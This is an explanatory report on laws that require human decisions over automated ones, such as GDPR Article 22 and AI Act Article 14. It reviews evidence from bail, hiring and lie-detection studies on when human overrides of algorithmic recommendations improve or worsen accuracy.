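# When Requiring a Human Decision Makes Outcomes Worse: Accuracy, Bias, Transparency and Safety

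## What human-decision rules require and why they exist

Many laws and policies require a person to make or approve certain decisions, even where a computer system could make them alone. Four drivers in the Netherlands took the ride-hailing company Uber to court under such a law after its software flagged them for suspected fraud and they lost their accounts. They argued that EU data protection law does not let a company make such a serious decision by machine alone, and that no person had played a real part in theirs. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that, in three of the four cases, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had reviewers, but it had not shown that they had enough information and authority to change the software's result, and nobody had heard the drivers' side.

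A human-decision requirement is a law, rule or policy under which a person must make, approve, supervise or be able to reverse a decision that a system could make alone. The system may be a large neural network or a simple programmed points table. The requirement prohibits or restricts automated decisions, which take effect without a person judging the individual case. It usually results in a "human in the loop" arrangement, in which the system advises or acts and a person approves each result or can change it.

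### The main forms

The most useful classification of human oversight policies comes from Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who thinks they create a false sense of security. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) sorts 41 documents from around the world by their central principle. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten concern a few contested risk-scoring tools in the United States. Green found them through searches, academic literature and news stories, so the counts are only a rough guide to how common each form is in law worldwide.

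Twenty of the 41, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Many are modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil, Bahrain and Uganda allow them but require protections for the people affected. The word "solely" weakens these restrictions because, read literally, it lets an organisation escape them by adding an employee who clicks "approve". This is nominal human review, in which a person formally decides but in practice passes on what the system produced.

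Fourteen documents stress discretion, the freedom of staff to depart from a system's advice. The ten American ones deal with statistical scores that forecast, for instance, whether a defendant will be arrested again or whether a child will end up in care. Northpointe, which developed the criminal risk score COMPAS, wrote that staff should use their professional judgment and override the score where appropriate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which scores reports of child neglect and abuse, stressed that supervisors keep "full discretion" over which reports to pursue. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. Canada's federal directive goes further than any of these by requiring a human to make decisions that are likely to have a high impact.

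The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" human input, largely because their drafters saw how easily an organisation could satisfy a bare ban. A Washington State law, for example, allows government agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". None of the seven defines the term precisely, but Green identifies three components in them: the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the system, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without relying on the system's answer. The EU data protection supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) has since defined oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. Whether oversight meets this definition is an empirical question, and a reviewer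 with full training and complete authority does not provide meaningful oversight if they make the decisions worse.

A right to human review on request leaves most decisions automated and brings in a person only when somebody objects. Green does not count it as a separate class, but twelve of the policies that restrict solely automated decisions include it. The individual has to know that the right exists and use it after the harm has begun. Some scholars, including Aziz Huq, doubt that a general right to a human decision is wise.

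The last form puts a person physically at the controls of a machine. Green's survey, which deals with government decisions about individuals, does not cover it. Airliners must carry two pilots although the autopilot does most of the flying, and Minneapolis has taken up a similar idea for self-driving cars. A driver or pilot may have only seconds to act, while a caseworker can put a file aside until the next day.

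### GDPR Article 22 and AI Act Article 14

Almost every discussion of human-decision rules mentions two European provisions. The older is Article 22 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refused loan normally would.

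Article 22's restriction on automated decisions has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Where EU or national law authorises the decision, that law must itself lay down suitable safeguards. The right to human review therefore matters most when one of the exceptions applies.

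The breadth of the exception depends on the meaning of "necessary", which is now in dispute. At present, if a human could do the job equally well, that can count against a company's claim that it needed to automate. The European Commission has proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, that the existence of a human alternative should no longer be enough by itself to defeat the claim. According to a trade union institute's study reported by Turki, Uber would have had a stronger case under the new wording. The proposal may not survive. According to the campaign network EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the member states' first compromise draft left out the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU, where those states sit, announced an agreed position on the wider data protection reform in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. The European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November,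 and the 2016 wording remains in force until the institutions agree.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so having an employee only click "approve" no longer takes a decision outside the rules. The Act also loosened those rules. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards, in effect since 5 February 2026.

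Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, software that sorts job applications, and credit scoring as examples of such systems. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, which is the main psychological obstacle to effective oversight.

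For most high-risk uses, Article 14 requires that a person be able to step in, but does not itself require a person to decide each case. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of camera footage, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law may waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most damage.

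The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) because, according to its preamble, technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service revised in October 2026, the rules for the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and biometric identification, start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Evidence on how such oversight performs therefore has to come from other rules and settings.

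### What the rules are for

Most of these rules reflect an old tension in public administration. Judges, social workers and benefits officers need fixed rules to treat everyone alike, but they also need discretion to respond to particular cases. Algorithms are supposed to provide consistency, and the human in the loop is supposed to restore flexibility. Green interprets the spread of these policies as an attempt to have both.

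Lawmakers require human decisions for various purposes, which they often leave unstated. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles a person might fill. The most familiar is catching errors, since a reviewer may notice that the data are wrong or that a case has a feature the system's designers never considered. A closely related role is correcting bias, by compensating when a system treats one group too harshly.

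Other purposes concern the person affected by the decision. A human decision-maker can give reasons, so someone who loses a benefit learns why and can dispute those reasons. A human can also be held responsible, so the public has somebody to question, discipline or sue. The rules also serve dignity, because many people feel treated as a data point when a machine decides about their liberty or livelihood. They may want a human to hear them even if the answer stays the same.

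Some rules also protect jobs, which Crootof and colleagues discuss under "warm body" roles. Their other reasons for involving a person include having a backup when the system fails and adding friction to slow the process so that people have time to object.

These purposes call for different evidence. Counting mistakes can show whether reviewers catch errors and how many extra mistakes people are accepting for the sake of dignity, but it cannot show whether a procedure respects dignity.

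### Person alone, system alone, person with system

Whether requiring a human decision helps or harms depends on how three arrangements compare: a person deciding alone, a system deciding alone, and a person deciding with a system's help. In an invented example, a platform has 1,000 drivers, of whom 100 commit fraud. Its software flags 110 accounts, 80 of them fraudulent and 30 honest. The 30 honest drivers are false positives, cases where the process finds something that is not there. The 20 fraudsters the software misses are false negatives.

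Now suppose a rule requires the platform to have an employee approve every suspension. The employee reviews the 110 flagged accounts and clears 40, of which 15 belong to honest drivers and 25 to fraudsters. Each clearance is an override, a decision to depart from the system's recommendation. Suppose also that without the software, the same employee would have suspended 40 honest drivers and missed 35 fraudsters.

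| Arrangement | Honest drivers suspended (false positives) | Fraudsters missed (false negatives) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| System alone | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Person with system | 15 | 45 | 60 |

Some of the 15 good overrides may rest on private information, meaning facts about a case that the person can see and the system cannot. For example, the employee might phone a driver and learn that a closed bridge explains the odd detours. Some of the 25 bad overrides may be noise, meaning unwanted variation in judgement. In such cases, a colleague, or the same employee on another day, would have suspended the driver based on the same file. A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same file, whether or not that answer is right.

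A human-decision requirement backfires only if the arrangement it produces does worse on a stated measure than the one it prevents. If the platform would otherwise have let the software decide, the rule backfires on total errors, which rise from 50 to 60. But it also halves the number of honest drivers who lose their income. If suspending one honest driver is as bad as missing *k* fraudsters, the software alone causes 30*k* + 20 units of harm, and the employee with the software causes 15*k* + 45. The rule therefore reduces total harm when *k* is greater than 5/3. The platform and its drivers will probably disagree about *k*, because the platform loses money to fraud and drivers lose income when they are suspended.

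The baseline matters just as much. Compared with the person alone, who makes 75 errors, the combination is an improvement, so a policy that introduces the software on condition that an employee keeps the final say looks like a success. Green points out that a ban on solely automated decisions has no effect in high-stakes public settings such as criminal justice and child welfare, because a human typically makes the final decision there already.

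Real data rarely cover all three arrangements: a person deciding alone, a person deciding with a system's recommendation, and the system deciding alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a way to compare them using one experiment that randomly assigns whether the human decision-maker sees the recommendation. Because researchers can work out what the system would have recommended in every case, they can also estimate how it would have done alone. The method's first application was a randomised trial of a risk score for judges deciding whether to impose cash bail, the money a defendant must put up to stay free before trial. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. Requiring a judge to decide therefore did not reduce accuracy in this trial,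 though it tested only one risk score and language models have improved a great deal since then.

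## How accurate people and algorithms are at the same decision

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before courts used software for bail decisions. In 1954, the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the facts in their head. In the mechanical method, somebody puts the facts into a fixed formula, such as a points table, and accepts the result. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both methods on the same task, such as predicting which students would fail or which prisoners would break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

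Four decades later there were 136 such studies, and *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* concluded that formulas had almost always been at least as accurate as the experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. An organisation that replaced its experts with a formula would often have seen little change in accuracy, but it would usually have saved money.

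### Why a simple formula can beat an expert

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, set out the difference between the two methods in a compact notation. Let Y be the outcome, for example whether a defendant misses a court date. The system predicts Y from recorded facts X, such as age and criminal record:

Ŷₘ = f(X)

A judge has X as well, but also private information U, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and noise ε, from sources such as tiredness or the defendant's manner:

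Ŷₕ = g(X, U, ε)

The judge therefore has more information than the system but also more sources of error. Whether the judge or the system predicts better depends on whether U improves the judge's predictions more than ε worsens them, and on how well f and g use the facts.

Statisticians make this precise by splitting up the squared error, the square of the gap between prediction and outcome. Take a defendant whose true chance of missing court is *p*, given everything in X and U. If the noise has no connection with the outcome, then:

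expected squared error = (average prediction − *p*)² + variance of the predictions + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the squared bias, where bias means any error that repeats, whether or not it involves prejudice. The second is noise. The third is irreducible, because even someone who knew *p* exactly could not tell whether this defendant would turn up.

In an invented example, a group of defendants has a 30% risk of missing court based on the recorded facts. The true risk is 25% for the half who have a relative to drive them there and 35% for the other half. The system has no record of relatives, so it predicts 30% for everyone and is always off by 5 percentage points. The expert notices the relatives and is right on average, but the expert's individual estimates scatter around the true risk with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

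| Part of the squared error | System | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Bias squared | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Irreducible | 0.2075 | 0.2075 |
| Total | 0.2100 | 0.2300 |

The system predicts more accurately despite having worse information because the expert's inconsistency adds more error than knowing about the relatives removes. If a relative changed the risk by 20 points in either direction, the system's squared bias would be 0.04 and the expert would be more accurate. Averaging the predictions of nine independent experts could also match the system's accuracy by cutting the noise to 0.0025, but courts don't have nine judges available for each bail hearing. Most of the error is irreducible, so even the better predictor is wrong about many defendants.

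Real judges are inconsistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases in which judges differed widely in their decisions even though cases were assigned to them at random. Some judges also seem to commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming less likely to grant a request because they have just granted one. Judges also don't always use all the information they have. In one experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

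Simple formulas also have an advantage over complicated ones because precise weights fitted to a limited set of past cases partly reflect accidents of those cases, which will not recur. *Psychological AI* describes a method that selects a few useful facts, fits a regression and then rounds the weights to predict better. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American pretrial score, also uses rounded weights, on nine factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than such older methods is mixed, probably because courts record only a few simple facts about each defendant.

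None of these tools is very accurate. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a tool rates a random person who goes on to offend as riskier than a random person who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. In a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73.

### Judges and an algorithm in New York

Bail decisions are a good way to compare people with algorithms because the judge's task is mainly to predict. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on what the defendant would do at home. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York City's judges with an algorithm, using records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm used gradient-boosted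 trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs included the current charge, the criminal record and age, but not race. In the paper's main results, "crime" mostly means failing to appear in court.

The main obstacle is that researchers see outcomes only for some cases, and the decisions under study determine which ones. This problem is called selective labels. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting it as a student consultant to a company that made very small loans. When an officer approved a loan that the software would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower repaid, but it had no such check on loans the officer refused and the software would have approved, because they were never made. Similarly, nobody can observe how a jailed defendant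 would have behaved if released.

If judges make good use of information missing from the data, the behavior of released defendants is a poor guide to how jailed defendants with the same recorded facts would have behaved. For example, two men may have identical records, but the judge may have jailed one of them because he threatened a witness in the courtroom.

Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the fact that New York's courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges faced similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and let the algorithm jail the ten it ranks as riskiest. That leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released, and the researchers know what all 80 did because the lenient judge really did release them. If fewer of them missed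 court than in the strict judge's group, the algorithm chose better.

This comparison works only where the algorithm jails people whom a judge released. To simulate a complete policy, the researchers also needed outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. They had to make assumptions about how much riskier these defendants were than their records suggested, so they tried a range of them.

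In the resulting simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time. These figures are upper estimates for a policy that no court has tried, but even a much smaller gain would matter because American judges make millions of such decisions each year.

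The judges did worst with high-risk defendants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account, they released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. The judges erred partly because they gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people harshly when the charge was serious.

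Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and using it to decide bail would have led to less crime than the judges' own decisions did. The model reproduced the judges' habits, including the bad ones, but applied them consistently. It also had no access to what the judges saw or heard in court. If that information had helped the judges on balance, the model should have done worse without it.

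The judges may have had other aims. For example, they may have accepted some extra risk so that a defendant could keep a job. Researchers call this the omitted-payoff problem. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their results held when they allowed for defendants' employment and marital status. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) goes further with the same New York data, developing a test for mistakes that neither private information nor a judge's general strictness could explain.

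The idea behind the test is that a competent judge with consistent standards should jail people who are riskier than those they release. Suppose half of the people a judge releases from one group go on to misbehave. Suppose the same judge also jails people from another group, although outcomes under more lenient judges show that at most 30% of them would have misbehaved. No private information can justify this pattern if the judge considers misconduct equally bad in both groups.

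Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind. The true share may be higher, because a judge can pass the test and still predict badly. Letting the algorithm make only the decisions where systematic mistakes occurred would have improved on the judges' record. Replacing the judges altogether had ambiguous effects that depended on how a policymaker weighed jailing against misconduct. Requiring a judge to decide every case in New York therefore prevents some clear improvements, but these results do not show that the city should automate every case.

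### Volunteers and risk scores

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) provides some of the best-known evidence in favour of people. Participants recruited online, few of whom knew anything about criminal justice, read short descriptions of real defendants from Florida and predicted who would reoffend within two years. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score. A majority vote of the participants was right for 67% of defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

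This result reflects poorly on COMPAS, which uses more than 130 variables. But Dressel and Farid also found that a linear formula using only age and the number of previous convictions performed almost as well as COMPAS. The experiment is therefore better evidence against expensive, complicated scores than against formulas in general. A majority vote also cancels much of the noise in a single judge's decision.

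Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly identical results. Participants learned after each answer whether it was correct, which helped them. Judges rarely get such feedback, and participants who did not get it were considerably less accurate. The algorithms also outperformed people in all three of the other datasets they examined.

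Big Think's *It’s pre-crime time again. (See Minority Report.)* reports that even with fuller case files, closer to what a judge might read, participants predicted new offences correctly 57% of the time, against 62% for the LSI-R, an established risk questionnaire. For returns to prison, the figures were 58% and 74%. Scientific American reported that researchers behind the earlier experiment contested the new results, though everybody agreed that neither people nor algorithms were close to perfectly accurate.

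Experiments like these can overstate or understate how accurate judges are. The volunteers got tidy summaries of relevant facts, while judges have to work through police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments, so the volunteers probably had less noise to deal with. But the volunteers never met the defendants and had no private information. In the notation above, the experiments mostly compare f(X) with g(X), so they help show how people combine facts but not whether judges benefit from being in the courtroom.

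### The randomised trial in Wisconsin

The strongest evidence for keeping the judge comes from the randomised bail trial described earlier, which tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool scores the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial, found that the scores had little overall effect on decisions and that the recommendations might be unnecessarily severe.

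*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* used interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge did not receive it, and in about 25% when the judge did. The advice therefore changed some decisions, but it did not change the judge's accuracy.

Testing the score on its own raised the selective-labels problem again. In 195 of the 943 cases decided without the recommendation, the judge released a defendant for whom the tool would have recommended bail, and the outcome was recorded. In another 89, the judge required bail where the tool would have recommended release, so nobody knows what those defendants would have done if released without bail. The researchers therefore calculated how the tool would have performed if all the unknown outcomes had been in its favour, and if all had been against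 it. Even under the most favourable assumption, the tool would have imposed bail on more people who did not need it than the judge did. It also made significantly more errors overall in predicting new violent crime.

How much this matters depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly better than the tool alone if one unnecessary bail order was at least 1.63 times as bad as one wrongful release. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data did not show clearly which was better, even at extreme values.

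These results can be consistent with those from New York because the two comparisons measure different things. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with judges at the same jailing rate, which tests which is better at identifying risky defendants. The Wisconsin researchers used the tool's recommendations without adjusting them to match the judge's rate. In those 943 cases, the tool would have recommended bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge required it for 25%. That difference partly reflects a local policy choice about how much risk to tolerate.

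A strict cut-off reduces accuracy most when the outcome is rare. Only about 5% of the defendants in the trial had a recorded new violent offence, so a rule that never required bail would probably have made fewer errors about violent crime than either the judge or the tool. The trial therefore shows that Dane County would have been unwise to automate this particular recommendation, but not that its judges rank defendants by risk better than a good algorithm would. A more lenient cut-off might have changed the result.

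The same researchers tested Llama 3, an open-weight language model from Meta. They gave it twelve facts about each defendant and told it to decide as a Dane County judge. Like the PSA, it required bail too often. A newer model with the same twelve facts would still lack whatever the judge learned in the courtroom. A more informative test would also give the model the police report and the lawyers' arguments, which contain some of the information that only the judge had.

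### When each side tends to win

Algorithms do best when a measurable outcome matches the purpose of the decision. Failure to appear in court nearly meets this standard for bail, because courts record it and preventing it is a central concern of bail law. Sentencing is harder to evaluate because judges also consider punishment and deterrence, and no later event shows whether they weighed these correctly. Even rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime, since it depends partly on where the police patrol.

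The setting also has to be stable, because a formula fitted to old cases works only if new ones resemble them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found too little evidence to say how well particular risk tools would perform outside the places and data researchers had tested them on. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020) found that people and a statistical model forecast about equally well, and warned that algorithms do not necessarily beat people in deeply uncertain settings. A person may notice that the world has changed before there are enough new cases to refit the formula.

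Good data can be hard to get even when datasets are large, because selective labels affect an algorithm's training as well as its evaluation. For example, a lender that has always refused people without a credit history has no repayment records to train an algorithm to predict which of them would repay.

Finally, people must have little private information that they can use well. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Such facts justify departing from a prediction when they are rare, easy to see and strongly linked to the outcome. A defendant's nervous manner is much weaker evidence, and a judge who overrides the formula because of every such impression will do worse than the formula.

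## What overrides do to accuracy

When a system makes recommendations and a person makes the final decisions, the person can change accuracy only by overriding recommendations, so a reviewer who approves everything has no effect on it. Whether decisions are more accurate with the person than with the system alone depends entirely on which recommendations the person overrides.

### The break-even rule

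Take a yes-or-no decision in which every case has one right answer. An override then either turns a wrong recommendation into a right decision or a right recommendation into a wrong one. Let *o* be the share of all cases that the person overrides, and let *q* be the share of those overrides in which the system was right. The person fixes errors in a share *o*(1 − *q*) of all cases and creates them in a share *oq*, so:

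change in accuracy = *o*(1 − *q*) − *oq* = *o*(1 − 2*q*)

Overrides improve accuracy only if the system was wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrode.

Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer overrides 80 recommendations, fixing 30 errors and creating 50. Here *o* is 0.08 and *q* is 50/80, or 0.625, so accuracy changes by 0.08 × (1 − 1.25) = −0.02, falling from 90% to 88%. The ride-hailing platform described earlier lost accuracy in the same way, with 25 bad overrides out of 40.

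This reviewer has some skill. Overriding 80 cases at random would have fixed about 8 errors and created about 72. The reviewer fixed almost four times as many errors and still made the results worse, because only 100 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong.

The test gets harder to pass as systems improve. The reviewer in the example overrides 30% of the wrong recommendations and about 5.6% of the right ones. If these rates stay the same as the system improves, the reviewer will override fewer wrong recommendations and more right ones.

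| System alone | Errors fixed per 1,000 cases | Errors created per 1,000 cases | System with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 44 | 81.6% |
| 90% | 30 | 50 | 88.0% |
| 95% | 15 | 53 | 91.2% |
| 99% | 3 | 55 | 93.8% |

In general, if the system's accuracy is *a*, overrides improve accuracy only if the reviewer is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. That threshold is 4 for a system that is 80% accurate, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The reviewer's ratio in the example is 5.4. Real reviewers may override a better system less often, which would limit the loss of accuracy, but the errors that remain may also be the hardest to spot.

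Disagreeing with the system is not a good enough reason to override it. Suppose a reviewer who is 80% accurate works with a system that is 90% accurate, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the system will be right in 18 of those. A reviewer who overrides the system every time they disagree will be right only 80% of the time. To improve on the system's 90%, they have to override only when their evidence is unusually strong.

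The rule counts all errors equally, so it needs weights when one kind of error does more harm than another, as with *k* in the platform example. It is also hard to apply when selective labels leave some outcomes unknown, as in bail decisions.

### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the effect of overrides despite these missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, details of the charge and a court officer's notes on mental illness or threats to others.

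Judges generally based their decisions on this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, so the outcome the researchers measured was close to the judges' official goal.

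Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, for example, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only to jail fewer people gets the same result as the algorithm in this comparison, because that judge still releases people in order of risk score. A judge does worse only by releasing riskier people than the algorithm would have chosen.

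Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. For each risk-score cut-off, they took the defendants at or below it and plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who later misbehaved. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%. They rarely had to extend it far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

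At the judges' existing release rates, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than releasing defendants at random would have, though this estimate is much less certain than the 90%, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The published article also reports the 90% and 10% figures and the finding that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The 2.4 points and the 70% come from the 2023 working paper.

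The judges did a poor job of choosing whom to jail, since the defendants they jailed were, if anything, less risky than those they released. Among the released defendants, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested before their case ended. The researchers estimated that the figure would have been 14.7% if the court had released everybody.

Differences in priorities do not explain these results. The pattern was similar for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests taken separately, and 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. Luck does not explain most of the pattern either, since a judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted their performance in the second. The results may differ from the Wisconsin trial's partly because the risk tool had a stricter cut-off there.

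The researchers then divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group to see what the stronger ones did differently. The stronger judges did not override the algorithm less often. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in almost the same way, and models trained to imitate each group from those facts performed about equally well. But the stronger judges did better than the model that imitated them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that information the algorithm did not have helped the stronger judges and misled the weaker ones.

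The weaker judges were less willing to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release defendants whom a court officer had flagged as a threat to others or as having another aggravating factor, even though these flags did predict misconduct. They also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often, which required them to guess what a defendant could afford. The stronger judges more often attached conditions that addressed the defendant's problems, such as supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol abuse.

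Unrelated events also affected the weaker judges. After hearing the case of someone accused of a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed. According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, weaker judges also told the researchers that they gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. Stronger judges gave more weight to substance abuse and ability to pay.

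It would be hard to select the stronger judges in advance. Their experience, legal training and politics were similar to those of the weaker judges. Police work was the only background factor that clearly predicted performance, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. A rule that gives every judge the final decision therefore gives it mostly to people whose overrides make decisions less accurate.

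Greater public scrutiny did not help much either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They soon returned to their usual habits, and defendants' misconduct changed little.

### Hiring managers and lie detection

Problems similar to those in bail decisions also appear in hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

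The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half of the workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training, so turnover was expensive. Workers hired after a firm introduced the test stayed substantially longer than comparable workers hired without it, which suggests the ratings contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant and passed over one with a higher test rating. The managers who made the most exceptions made hires who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for applicants' ratings. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, these hires should have been the best. Data from some of the firms also gave no sign that exceptions raised output per hour, as they might have if managers were trading length of service for faster workers.

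This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment. The data did not record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. Managers who made many exceptions may also have faced unusually weak green applicants. The researchers tried to limit both problems, and their sample included 91,000 hires by 445 managers after testing began. But they compared managers with different habits, so their results cannot show that any particular exception was a mistake.

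Laboratory studies avoid these difficulties because the researchers know the right answers. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether short written accounts of events such as operations and car accidents were truthful. Each account came with a judgement from a fictitious AI lie detector that participants believed was real. The researchers set it to be right either 89% or 54% of the time and told participants which level applied. Participants then rated each account on a scale from certainly deceptive to certainly truthful.

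The researchers scored the ratings by AUC, the measure used earlier for pretrial risk tools. The more accurate detector scored 0.90 by itself, but people using it scored 0.76. That is a large loss in the ability to separate lies from truths, although AUC is not the percentage of correct answers. With the less accurate detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector by itself scored 0.54, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

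Participants departed most from the detector when it classified an account as a lie, and more so when its confidence was higher. This could partly be because someone who always gives cautious ratings will end up further from extreme ones. But when the detector classified an account as truthful, their departures did not grow with its confidence in the same way. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and find it socially costly to call somebody a liar. Reluctance to accuse may be sensible in ordinary life, where most statements are true, but half of the accounts in the experiment were lies.

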